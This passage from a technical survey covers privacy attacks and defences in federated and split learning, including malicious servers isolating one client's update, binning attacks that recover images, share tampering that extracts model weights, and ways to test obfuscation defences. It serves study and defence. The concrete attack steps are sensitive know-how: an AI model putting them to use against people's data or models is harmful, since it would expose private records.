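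This particular weakness disappears if every client takes part in every round, which would be easier for a few hospitals than for a million phones. The server can still sometimes separate clients, because the model also changes between rounds. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) gives a small example with the same two clients in both rounds. The server sends a weight of −1 in the first round and 1 in the second, gets two different equations, and solves them for both clients' gradients. The attack requires a very simple model whose gradient formula the server knows.

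### Why sums protect less in vertical learning

The sum in ordinary federated learning combines data about different people, but in vertical learning it combines different facts about the same person, so every customer or patient still has a separate result.

Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, ran a membership attack on the sites' separate results and on the merged result. Their tensor decomposition finds patterns of gene activity across many types of immune cell, using data from 261 people with and without lupus. When each site had different people, the attack had an AUC of 0.906 on the separate results and 0.609 on the merged result alone. Merging helped small sites most, since the AUC for separate results was 0.98 with 20 people per site and 0.61 with 130.

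In the vertical case, each site had different cell types from the same people. Each site computed a table of how similar each pair of people was, and the coordinator added up the tables. Adding them gave no protection, because anyone who saw the sum could recover each person's scores exactly, and the membership AUC was 1.000. When the sites kept the sum hidden, did the next steps by secure computation and released only the gene patterns, the AUC was again 0.609.

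Faes and colleagues simulated secure aggregation instead of running it. Their figure of 0.609 is for an attacker who sees only the ten final patterns. Secure aggregation can only add, so a coordinator that computes the patterns from a secure sum would first see a larger table, which they didn't attack.

Their method isn't a neural network, but the same reasoning applies to FedVS, whose server decodes the sum of all clients' activations for each example. In its main image test, each client multiplied its part of the picture by a matrix. Adding the results is the same as multiplying the whole picture by one large matrix, so the server sees what a single client with the whole picture and one fully connected layer would send in ordinary split learning. The server can't tell which client contributed what, but rebuilding the picture doesn't require that. If it had similar complete pictures, it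 could try to train a substitute for all the clients together, as FORA does for one.

FedVS also leaves a client out of the sum if that client is too slow to share its weights. If a later round includes the client, the server could subtract an example's earlier sum from its new one. The result would be roughly the client's activations for that example, provided the weights had changed little in between. Both attacks are inferred from how the protocol works, and it is unclear how good the rebuilt data would be. The substitute would be harder to train on data from a bank and a shop than on pictures, because the server would need records that combine both companies' features.

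### Readable models and returned gradients

A server model that its owner can read is also a revealed result. PCAT and the leak in *Split Without a Leak* both rely on it.

Clients in federated learning also receive every version of the global model. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a class of attacks that track how a model's outputs for a record change during training. Secure aggregation shouldn't stop these attacks, since it leaves the global models visible. An attacker who couldn't tell the clients apart would learn only that some client had the record.

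Keeping the model encrypted until training ends would hide the intermediate versions but not the final one. It is also slow. Capano and colleagues found that training entirely on protected data can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning with protected sums was about ten times faster than fully protected training, but it reveals the combined update in every round.

Clients also receive gradients, and summing the activations does not obscure them. A client in FedVS could therefore try to infer labels from these gradients, as in ordinary vertical learning, however many clients contributed to the sum, although nobody tested this on FedVS itself. The BlindFL tests suggest that hiding each party's weights and their gradients from that party could prevent this.

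Summing might make it harder to copy the server model through gradient queries, because a client would know only its own part of the input for which the server calculated the gradient. This too is untested, and summing wouldn't stop Train-ME, which makes no gradient queries.

### Limiting the leak with noise

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal, including to attacks that nobody has invented yet. It requires randomness in the calculation. For any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible results, the probabilities must satisfy

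P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it) + δ,

and the same with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible and the record is equally likely to be in or out, an attacker can guess correctly at most 73% of the time when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a guarantee. The "low privacy" level in a genomics contest described in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) had an ε of 200.

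The usual way to train with differential privacy is to shorten any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then add random noise to the sum of the gradients. Later calculations on the noisy result can't weaken the privacy guarantee, but each further round of training weakens it. Differential privacy can also protect a client's whole dataset instead of a single record, but this requires more noise.

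Secure aggregation reduces the noise that clients need to add. Suppose the sum of 100 clients' updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the server can see every update, each client must add noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 100. Independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of clients. If the server sees only the sum, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the sum the required 10. Capano and colleagues found that systems combining secure aggregation with added noise most often have each client add part of the noise in this way, because it has the least overhead.

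*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) combines noise with the additive secret sharing described earlier. Each client adds noise to its gradient and divides the result into shares for several servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and a final server reconstructs only the noisy sum. Wei and colleagues report substantially higher accuracy than with client-added noise alone, and stronger privacy than with secret sharing alone. Any gain in accuracy must come from adding less noise, since dividing a number into shares and adding them up again doesn't change it.

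Elkordy and colleagues measured the leak from a simple MNIST model when noise is added after the secure sum. With two clients, going from almost no noise (an ε of 5,000) to strong noise (an ε of 5) cut the measured leak from 0.234% to 0.056%. With 1,000 clients, the leak fell only from 0.046% to 0.034%. Noise also made the model much less accurate. With 1,000 clients, accuracy was above 90% at an ε of 5,000 but below 50% at an ε of 10. They conclude that many clients and a little noise can give as much privacy as heavy noise. That holds for the average leak they measured, but an ε of 5,000 gives practically no worst-case guarantee, and Ngo and colleagues' attack succeeds even when the average leak is small.

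*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports what noise costs on Texas 100, a set of 67,330 hospital records in 100 classes:

| Noise | Accuracy | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.79 |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

At an ε of 8, the attack did much worse than the formal limit allows. The limit covers the strongest possible attacker, while this attack only compared losses. The model was trained in one place, without secure aggregation. In the same work, an attempt to protect whole clients in a federation of five organisations failed because the noise prevented the model from learning.

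Some groups use secure aggregation alone. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for analysing gene activity, does this and relies on experiments to identify settings that seem safe enough. Small medical studies may have little choice. Faes and colleagues could not recover their gene patterns at any meaningful level of differential privacy, and estimate that doing so would take data from at least 1,000 people. The noise needed for differential privacy therefore harms results most in small federations, where a sum also gives each client the least protection.

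## What happens when parties collude or break the protocol?

SplitHappens hides a client's activations only if its two servers don't collude. Both receive the same masked number, and each holds one of the two keys needed to test whether a number is smaller than the mask. In the earlier example, numbers ran from 0 to 7, the mask was 5 and the masked activation was 3. If the servers pool their keys, they can run the test on any number. They find that 4 is smaller than the mask and 5 isn't, so the mask is 5 and the activation was 3 − 5 = −2. Each test can halve the range of possible masks, so a 32-bit mask takes 32 tests.

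Colluding servers can also add their shares of the weights to get the whole server model. They then know as much as the server in ordinary U-shaped split learning, so the SDAR and PCAT attacks would work again. If a separate dealer made the keys, either server could collude with the dealer instead, because the dealer knows the mask.

Collusion leaves no trace in the protocol. The servers only have to exchange copies of what they received, and if they kept records, they could do this years after training. No experiment can rule that out, so the assumption that the servers are independent has to be justified by their ownership, contracts and reputation. The assumption is weak if one company hired the other, or if both servers run the same software and a single flaw lets an intruder into both. A hospital might reasonably trust two servers run by a cloud company and a university more than two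 run by a cloud company and its subcontractor.

With more machines, the client can choose a higher collusion threshold T, but it then has to give up either speed or tolerance of slow workers. Suppose 40 workers use Lagrange coding to compute a function of degree 2. The recovery threshold, 2(K + T − 1) + 1, gives these limits:

| Collusion threshold T | Workers that may be late, with the data in 5 pieces | Pieces the data can have, if 11 workers may be late |
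|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 14 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 |

Each worker processes as much data as one piece holds, so in the last column, raising T from 1 to 14 multiplies its work by 14.

In secure aggregation, the server may collude with some of the clients. The security proof for one influential protocol holds even if a malicious server controls up to 33 of 100 clients. The proof also requires a trusted registry of the clients' public keys, because without one the server could invent as many clients as it wanted.

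### Making every update but one disappear

A malicious server can get a single client's update out of a secure sum without accomplices. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the real model to the client it wants to spy on and a sabotaged model to everyone else. In the sabotaged model, the weights that feed into a ReLU are all 0 and the biases are 0 or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 for every input. Small changes to the weights don't change this, so the gradients for those weights are 0 too.

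In the earlier secure aggregation example, clients A, B and C had updates of 23, 40 and 11. If B and C receive the sabotaged model, their updates are 0 and the sum is 23, which is A's update. The attack works equally well with a million clients. If clients return trained weights instead of gradients, B and C return the sabotaged weights unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum. The last layer's biases usually still get a gradient, because no ReLU follows them, but these biases are a tiny share of the parameters.

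Better cryptography can't prevent this. A trusted person who collected the updates and announced only their sum would still announce 23. The security proofs treat the clients' inputs as fixed, but in federated learning each input depends on the model the server sent. As in feature-space hijacking, the server decides what the client computes. Splitting the updates into shares for several servers wouldn't help either if one party still distributes the models and learns the sum. The same attack should therefore work on GPBACC's combined model, apart from its decoding errors.

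Once the server has isolated an update, it can use any of the attacks on single gradients, and these have improved. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that first uses division to recover each example that is the only one in its batch to activate some unit. The server then subtracts the recovered examples' contributions from the gradient, which leaves other examples alone in their units, and repeats the process. The attack recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, from a network that the server had trained honestly. It needs a gradient from a single training step and a network whose first layer is fully connected, so it wouldn't work directly on most image networks.

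The clients with the sabotaged model can easily notice that all their gradients are 0. If they refuse to take part in the sum, too few clients remain for the protocol to finish, which protects the victim. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that is harder to notice. It changes the gradients of as few as two parameters, and tests whether the victim has a particular record:

1. The server trains the victim's copy of the model so that one chosen unit activates only for that record.
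2. It switches off the same unit in everyone else's copy, which otherwise works almost normally.
3. It looks at the gradients for that unit in the sum. If they aren't 0, the victim's batch probably contained the record.

In tests on three datasets of small photographs, the attack detected every image that was present and was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images. Its false alarms came from similar images. The server in this attack can test whether one client's data contains a specific image, which Ngo and colleagues' honest-but-curious server cannot do.

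### Checking that everyone received the same model

Both attacks require different clients to receive different models in the same round. Clients can check for this by each signing a short fingerprint of the model they received and comparing fingerprints. The signatures are necessary because clients normally communicate through the server, which could otherwise replace the fingerprints. This check can add a round of messages.

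Pasquini and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra round. Each pair of clients computes its masks from both a shared secret and the model received, so the masks cancel only if the models are identical. Suppose A receives the real model and the others the sabotaged one. A uses masks of 58 with B and 30 with C, as before, but B now computes 12 for its mask with A, and C computes 80. B and C still agree on 71. Modulo 97, the clients send:

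- A: 23 + 58 + 30 = 14
- B: 0 − 12 + 71 = 59
- C: 0 − 80 − 71 = 43

The server gets a sum of 19 instead of 23. It can't predict the mismatched masks, so it learns nothing about A's update from this sum.

The method can't protect clients from a harmful model that the server sends to all of them. It also doesn't suit asynchronous training, in which clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues call that case an open problem.

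### Altered models that keep examples apart

Other attacks recover many clients' data at once by altering the model so that the clients' examples stay separate in the sum. Most use binning. The server gives many units the same weights, so that each measures, for example, the average brightness of the picture. It gives them different biases, so that one unit activates above a brightness of 0.2, the next above 0.4 and so on. If a batch has one picture with a brightness of 0.3 and another with 0.5, both activate the first unit but only the brighter one activates the second. The server subtracts the second unit's gradients from the first's to isolate the darker picture, then divides as before. To make the subtraction exact, it also gives all these units the same weights to the next layer.

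With many clients, too many pictures end up in the same bin. In *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the server avoids this by adding convolutional filters at the start of the network. In each client's copy, a different few of these filters pass the picture on unchanged and the rest output 0. Pictures from different clients therefore affect different weights in the next layer and don't mix in the sum, so the server also learns whose pictures they are.

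LOKI requires clients to accept extra layers that do nothing useful for the task. *ARES* removes this requirement by using a fully connected layer that the network already has. Binning at that layer gives the server the layer's input activations, which the server must then turn back into pictures. To make this easier, the server gives the first layer random weights and has later layers pass their inputs on unchanged. It then searches for the simplest picture that fits the activations, since most photographs can be described with only a few wave patterns. ARES attacks secure sums by using separate filters for each client, as LOKI does.

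Scale-MIA, an earlier attack that also keeps the network's architecture, trains a decoder to turn the activations into pictures. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends binning to text. Its attack, NeuroImprint, alters the small set of added weights that clients train. Modern training methods mix information from successive updates, so NeuroImprint is designed to give each training example a separate unit that changes only once.

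| Attack | What the server changes | What else it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI (Zhao and colleagues) | Adds layers, with different filters for each client | Clients that accept the layers | 5,290 of 6,400 CIFAR-100 images from 100 clients in one round |
| Scale-MIA (as tested in *ARES*) | Weights | Part of the training data | Error of about 0.001 for 32 CIFAR-10 images and 0.002 for 256 |
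| *ARES* | Weights, with different filters for each client | Data with a simple description | Error below 0.00001 for 320 and 640 images from 10 clients |
| NeuroImprint (Shi and colleagues) | The added weights and their activation functions | Similar public text | 59% to 79% of training examples |

The ARES and Scale-MIA errors are averages, so they don't show how many images an attacker could recognise. In the direct comparison of the two attacks, the ARES scores for 32, 64 and 256 images are identical to those from a test without secure aggregation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well ARES works when the attacker sees only the sum of the clients' updates.

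Checking that everyone has the same model would stop LOKI and the version of ARES in the table, but not the underlying binning technique. An earlier attack, Robbing the Fed, can use one model for everyone, and Zhao and colleagues note that it still recovers many examples from a secure sum of single gradients if the added layer is large enough.

### Can clients spot an altered model?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that such attacks aren't a serious threat in practice because clients can easily detect or defeat them. If the server adds a layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores the layer when the client loads the weights. Filters that pass pictures on unchanged are easy to recognise because one entry is much larger than the others. A subtler attack, SEER, trains the harmful weights instead of setting them by hand. But it depends on batch normalisation, which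 makes the examples in a batch affect one another, and many newer networks don't use it. Several local training steps also tend to overwrite SEER's changes.

Wang and Li add a general detector. The client first trains for five steps on 128 of its own examples and records the average, spread and largest value of the weights in a few vulnerable layers. It does not take part if any of these changes abnormally between steps. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but would take longer on a phone.

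Little experimental evidence supports the detector. In normal training, the highest anomaly scores stayed below 4,000, while an attack on the last layer produced scores of nearly 100 billion. But the main results give scores only for that attack, which an older test already detects. Wang and Li show that the older test misses binning, but they don't give their own detector's scores for it.

ARES appeared later and avoids some of these checks. It adds no layers, and its first layer has random weights, so a client that looks for pass-through filters only in the first layer wouldn't find any. The client would have to inspect the later layers too, where the fully connected layer's identical rows of weights should look suspicious. NeuroImprint is harder to notice from the model's performance, because a later normalisation step cancels the output of the altered part. Wang and Li's conclusion that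 detection can handle all known attacks therefore looks premature. Their checks also have to run in the client's software, which on a phone often comes from the company that runs the server.

### Clients that alter their shares

A client can avoid relying on two independent servers by holding one of the two shares itself. Many secure inference protocols work this way. The server has a trained model, and the client has a private input. After each layer, each party holds one share of the result. At the end, the server sends the client its share of the final result, so only the client learns the prediction.

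Most of these protocols assume that the client is honest but curious. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic for a public service with many anonymous clients. They show that a malicious client can use its shares to cancel the ReLUs. Suppose a unit's value is −4, which is 93 modulo 97, split into shares of 30 for the client and 63 for the server. The ReLU would normally replace this value with 0. If the client enters 40 instead of 30, the shares add up to 103, which is 6 modulo 97, and the ReLU leaves the 6 unchanged. The client then subtracts 10 from its share of the result, which restores the value to −4.

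With the ReLUs cancelled, the network is a series of weighted sums. If the client adds 1 to its share of a value entering the last layer, each output changes by exactly the weight connecting that value to the output. The client can then work backward, setting up equations for the weights in earlier layers. Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovered the weights perfectly, with 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only predictions. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on its depth.

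Such an attack can still take many queries. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacks similar protocols when the client sees only the predicted class. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, its method needs fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so copying all of them could take more than 500 million queries. Limiting queries would make this impractical, although an attacker could still copy individual layers.

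The two servers in SplitHappens and its predecessor also compute on shares, and Khan and colleagues describe no check for a server that alters its shares. A malicious server could try the same attack on the other server's half of the weights, especially in *Make Split, not Hijack*, where both servers see the predictions.

### Authenticating the shares

Muse stops the attack by attaching a tag to each value, equal to the value times a secret key that the server picks. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97 and the key is 13. A value of 6 has the tag 78. If the client changes the value to 16, the correct tag becomes 208, which is 14 modulo 97. To change its share of the tag by the right amount, the client would have to know the key. A guess would be right once in 97 attempts here, but almost never with a realistic modulus. If the tags don't match, the client doesn't get the prediction.

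This ensures that a client gains no extra information by cheating on the shares, but the client can still use the model's ordinary predictions to train an imitation.

According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, Muse is 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients. It builds on Delphi, an honest-but-curious protocol. Compared with Delphi, it took about 2.2 times as long on a CIFAR-10 network and needed 20 times as much communication in the preparation phase. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, which doesn't match the measured running times.

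Most of the communication in Muse comes from the ReLUs, which later protocols handle more efficiently. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, redesigned this step and, according to Xu and colleagues, made the whole protocol at least four times as efficient. SIMC 2.0 uses the most resource-intensive cryptography for less of the ReLU calculation and speeds up the weighted sums. It runs 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC on common image networks.

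*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) uses function secret sharing for the ReLUs instead. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CRISP took 22.4 seconds and 136 MB after preparation, compared with SIMC's 34.5 seconds and 2,244 MB. Preparation took another 16.4 seconds.

CRISP's tags have a weakness that Fang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The protocol works modulo a power of two instead of a prime. If a client shifts a value by half the modulus, the tag should change by the key times half the modulus, which is 0 whenever the key is even. The check would therefore miss the shift for half of all keys. Such a shift turns negative numbers into positive ones, which is what the attack on ReLUs requires. Fang and colleagues cite a remedy that uses a larger modulus for the tags. But they ran their tests with 32-bit numbers, so the reported times may not include it.

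Protection against malicious parties is also becoming practical for language models. Mosformer, a system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading honest-but-curious protocols, not counting preparation time. But it uses three parties and is secure only if no two of them collude.

### Finding false results in coded computing

In coded computing, the master doesn't need tags to find false results, because correct results lie on a known type of curve. In the first Lagrange example, three workers squared their shares of the number 5, and their results lay on a curve of degree 2. With two more workers, at points 6 and 7, the five correct results are 61, 75, 54, 95 and 4.

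Suppose the second worker returns 80 instead of 75. The master looks for a curve of degree 2 that passes through at least four of the five results. Only the correct curve does, because two different curves of degree 2 meet at most twice, so a wrong curve could match at most two of the correct results plus the false one. The master therefore knows that the second result is false and can ignore it.

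With only one extra worker, the master would notice that the four results don't fit together but couldn't tell which was wrong. With 40 workers, five pieces of data and T = 10, the master needs 29 results. If every worker responds on time, the 11 spare results are enough to correct five false ones, since each correction takes two.

The check is less precise with the real-valued shares of Analog Lagrange coding. Rounding moves even honest workers' results slightly off the curve, so the master has to allow small deviations, and a dishonest worker can pass off a small false change as rounding error. For most functions, GPBACC's approximate results don't lie on an exact curve, so it needs a different kind of check.

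Workers who pass every check can still steal the data. In the same example, any two workers can return the correct squares and recover the 5 by pooling their shares.

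## How do noise and trained obfuscation compare, and how should a defence be tested?

SplitHappens hides a client's activations but takes at least 120 times as long as unprotected training. Several faster defences let the server read what the client sends but are meant to make it less useful to an attacker. The client can add noise, send fewer numbers, or train its layers to discard details. Most of these defences have no proof that they work, so support for them comes from tests against known attacks, and some of those tests are much weaker evidence than they seem.

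### What each defence changes

NoPeek, from 2020, adds a penalty to training. The parties minimise

ℓ + α·DCor(x, f(x)),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, f(x) the client's activations and α the strength of the penalty. DCor, or distance correlation, is high when inputs that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. Suppose three one-pixel pictures have a brightness of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the client sends 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8. Every distance has doubled, so the correlation is perfect. The penalty favours activations whose spacing reveals less about the pictures. But a low correlation doesn't make activations impossible to invert. A codebook that swaps each brightness for an unrelated one would give a low correlation, and anyone with the codebook could undo it.

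Li, Rakin and colleagues, in *ResSFL*, train the client against a simulated attacker. Each training step has two parts:

1. The client adjusts a practice decoder, D, to make D(f(x)) as similar to x as possible, measured by SSIM.
2. The client and server keep D fixed and adjust their own layers to minimise ℓ + λ·SSIM(D(f(x)), x). This favours activations that are easy to classify but hard to decode.

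The activations also pass through a narrow layer, with 8 channels instead of 128. A strong practice decoder needs over three times as much computation as the client model, and early in training the client does not yet resist reconstruction. An organisation with more computing power therefore prepares the client's layers on another dataset. The clients then continue training with a simple decoder that they update every fifth step, which adds 27% to a client's computation. The protection depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Layers prepared on CIFAR-10 protected CIFAR-100 images well, but layers prepared on CIFAR-100 left CIFAR-10 images with a reconstruction error of 0.005, far below the target of 0.02.

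Adding noise is simpler than trained obfuscation. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added several levels of noise to CIFAR-100 activations, and only the strongest (ε = 0.1) prevented reconstruction. In their own method, the client switches off a random selection of its model's weights at each step, using probabilities learned in training. They report that this method is more accurate and more resistant to attacks than earlier ones.

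*Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) combines noise with randomised responses. The client keeps its K largest activations and caps each at C. It then replaces almost half of them with 0 at random and adds noise to the rest. The server does much the same to the gradients it returns, which protects its own data.

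Their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the noise their method prescribes, which has a scale of 4KC/ε. C, the largest activation allowed, was 10, and K was half the number of activations. For a client with 64 activations and an ε of 4, the scale is 320, or 32 times C. The model may still have worked because the server also has its own features for each example, or the experiments may have used less noise than the formula requires.

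LightSplit, by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, reduces how many numbers the client sends. For example, a client with activations of 0.9 and 0.5 could send only (0.9 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.99. Activations of 0.7 and 0.7 would give the same number, so the server couldn't tell which pair the client had. LightSplit uses a fixed random matrix to combine thousands of activations into between 1/8 and 1/32 as many numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between examples, so the server can still tell classes apart. An optional penalty, called compaction, pulls examples of the same class together. Ideally, the server then learns what cats typically look like but little about any particular cat.

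| Defence | Accuracy without and with the defence | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| NoPeek (Gao and Zhang) | CIFAR-10: 93.2% and 62.6% at the strongest setting | PCAT |
| ResSFL (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-100: 68.5% and 67.5%; FaceScrub (faces): 82.2% and 65.2% | Decoders trained with full knowledge of the client model |
| Noise (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-100: 51% and 39% at an ε of 0.1 | A search for inputs that fit the activations and gradients |
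| Noise with randomised responses (Mao and colleagues) | CIFAR-100: 76.2%, and 65.3% at an ε of 1 or 74.4% at an ε of 4 | Property inference and data reconstruction |
| LightSplit (Cihangiroglu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10: 87.2% and 82.0% to 84.5%; CIFAR-100: 59.5% and 51.3% to 56.5% | SDAR, FORA and UnSplit |

Cihangiroglu and colleagues say LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy with up to 32 times fewer numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it kept 86% to 88% with 32 times fewer. Their accuracy figures also come from a different network than their SDAR results, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost for a given amount of protection against SDAR.

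### NoPeek against UnSplit and PCAT

Erdoğan and colleagues tested UnSplit against NoPeek on MNIST, with a three-layer client model. The reconstruction error was 0.065 without the defence and 0.078 with it at a penalty weight of 1, so NoPeek seems to have raised the error by 20%.

But the defended client had trained for 10 passes over the data and the undefended one for 20. UnSplit works better on trained clients. At the same depth, its error fell from 0.099 before any training to 0.065 after 20 passes, so stopping at 10 passes could explain the whole difference. The results for different penalties are also evidence against NoPeek being the cause, since the error was higher at a weight of 0.1 (0.083) than at a weight of 1. A fair comparison would train both clients for the same number of passes and give the attacker the same knowledge and computing time against each.

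NoPeek did not stop UnSplit from copying the client model. With NoPeek, the copy was 96.35% accurate and the client's own model was 96.34% accurate. Without it, the copy was 93.75% accurate and the client's own model about 98%.

PCAT gave a similar result in a better-controlled test. Gao and Zhang gave NoPeek's penalty a weight of α and the ordinary loss 1 − α. On MNIST, raising α from 0 to 0.8 lowered the client's accuracy from 99.00% to 94.33% and the copy's from 98.01% to 92.55%. On CIFAR-10, raising it to 0.6 lowered the client's accuracy from 93.2% to 62.61% and the copy's from 82.77% to 55.13%. NoPeek lowered the copy's accuracy mostly by lowering the client's, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between them shrank from 10.4 to 7.5 percentage points. This makes sense because PCAT doesn't need the activations.

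### How much a stronger attacker matters

Li and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-100, first against a simple decoder and then against the best of four decoders. Without a defence, the model was 68.5% accurate and the reconstruction error was 0.005.

| Defence | Accuracy | Error with the simple decoder | Error with the best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on activations | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
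| Randomly setting activations to 0 | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Narrow layer alone | 63.4% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

The correlation penalty raised the error tenfold against the simple decoder, but less than fourfold against the best one. Testing with only the simple decoder would have greatly overstated the protection the penalty gave.

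ResSFL did best, but the comparison favoured it. Its layers had extra training on CIFAR-10, and it was trained against a decoder with the same design as the strongest one in the test. An attacker with a different design, such as SDAR, might do better. Li and colleagues also added noise to a finished model without retraining it, which makes noise appear to reduce accuracy more than it has to. When Gao and Zhang trained a Tiny ImageNet model with noisy activations, it lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

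How strong a defence appears also depends on the measure used. Images rebuilt under ResSFL had an SSIM of 0.547, and He and colleagues count images as unrecognisable only below 0.3. Pixel error alone would suggest much stronger protection.

An attacker who knows about a defence will also adapt to it. In the SDAR tests of LightSplit, the server's imitation client sensibly used the same projection as the real one, but the attack kept the settings its designers had chosen for ordinary activations. At the shallower of two splits, sending an eighth as many numbers raised SDAR's error from 0.008 to 0.016, and sending a thirty-second as many, with strong compaction, raised it to 0.149.

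That last figure is too high to be a good measure of privacy. A uniform image in CIFAR-10's average colour has an error of about 0.06, so an attacker who ignored the activations could have got a lower error by submitting that image. The attack had evidently broken down, and the same attack with different settings might recover more.

### When the attack is what failed

UnSplit failed even more clearly in the LightSplit tests. Its error on the digits and clothes, excluding the background, rose by 27% on MNIST and by 8% or 9% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures barely changed with the number of values the client sent or the strength of the compaction, and every picture UnSplit rebuilt was black. In an extra check at a deeper split, UnSplit scored the same against client models that had failed to learn the task at all as it did against working models.

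Cihangiroglu and colleagues attribute the constant scores to the projection. But a black picture has the same error whatever the client sent, so these scores don't measure LightSplit's protection. The scores may be constant because UnSplit fitted its copy of the client to projected activations without including the projection in that copy. The server knows the projection, so an attacker could easily add it.

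Some attacks fail even without a defence. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, found that UnSplit and feature-space hijacking both fail on client models made entirely of fully connected layers. A useless defence added to such a client would therefore appear to work if it were tested with UnSplit. An attack's failure is evidence for a defence only if the attack succeeds on the same network without that defence.

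Semenov and colleagues argue that these networks protect data by themselves. They prove that rotating the data and the first layer's weights in opposite directions leaves the activations unchanged, so many different datasets fit what the server sees. The proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about what the data look like. An attacker who knows the data are photographs can rule out most rotations. The experiments also covered only two attacks.

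They also point out that pixel error often disagrees with human judgement, and suggest using Fréchet inception distance (FID). But FID compares the rebuilt images with the real ones as a group, so sharp pictures of the wrong people could still score well. Reporting several measures and showing the rebuilt images is safer.

*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) re-examined four sets of experiments from one research programme. One set was meant to test whether a server could read each token from its activation, but the software compared the server's guess with the next token. For the text "the patient has diabetes", it would have marked a correct reading of "patient" as wrong, because the answer key had "has" in that position. A perfect attack would have scored badly, so the defence would have seemed to work.

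Control tests can catch such mistakes. The attack should succeed on unprotected data and do no better than chance when the answers are shuffled. In another set of experiments, only four of the 24 required attacks passed their control tests. The other 20 couldn't be used to show that a defence was safe, but the four that passed still showed that 13 of 19 configurations were unsafe. The other six configurations were unusable for other reasons, such as poor accuracy. Politis and Pappas chose these cases after seeing the results, so the numbers don't measure how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

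Varying the strength of the defence also helps, since a working attack should do worse as the noise increases. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, lowering ε from 4 to 0.1 should have made the noise 40 times as large. But the reconstruction error on MNIST rose only from 1.92 to 2.02, so the attack may have been failing at every setting.

### Why a low mutual-information estimate proves nothing

Instead of running an attack, some researchers estimate the mutual information between the inputs and the activations. One common method trains a network, T, to distinguish real pairs of inputs and activations from mismatched pairs. It then calculates

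(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

With exact averages, the result cannot exceed the true mutual information, but it can be far below it. Politis and Pappas give an extreme example in which a client's input is one of 256 equally likely symbols and the client sends it unprotected. The true mutual information is 8 bits. If T has learned nothing and always outputs 0, the formula gives 0 − log(1) = 0, as if the message contained no information about the input.

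A high estimate can therefore reveal a leak, but a low one may only mean that T was badly trained. With limited data, the estimate can also be too high or too low. A privacy guarantee needs an upper limit on the leak, which Analog Lagrange coding was meant to provide.

### Testing every message and every goal

One defence that Politis and Pappas examined hides a client's real activations among decoys. In tests that used only the activations, what the server learned stayed within the allowed limit. But the client also returns gradients, and these are exactly 0 for the decoys because the client's loss leaves them out. In all nine training runs, the gradients were enough to tell every real row from the decoys in the batches inspected. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise removed this particular leak with little downside. A test therefore has to give the attacker everything a real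 server would receive.

Labels can leak through the gradients too, but Cihangiroglu and colleagues do not test LightSplit against label inference. They also exclude malicious servers, as do Li and colleagues, who say that a malicious server could neutralise any defence of this kind.

A defence can also make one attack harder and another easier. Gao and Zhang added noise to activations in a Tiny ImageNet model and ran PCAT against it:

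| Noise level | Accuracy of the real model | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Reconstruction error |
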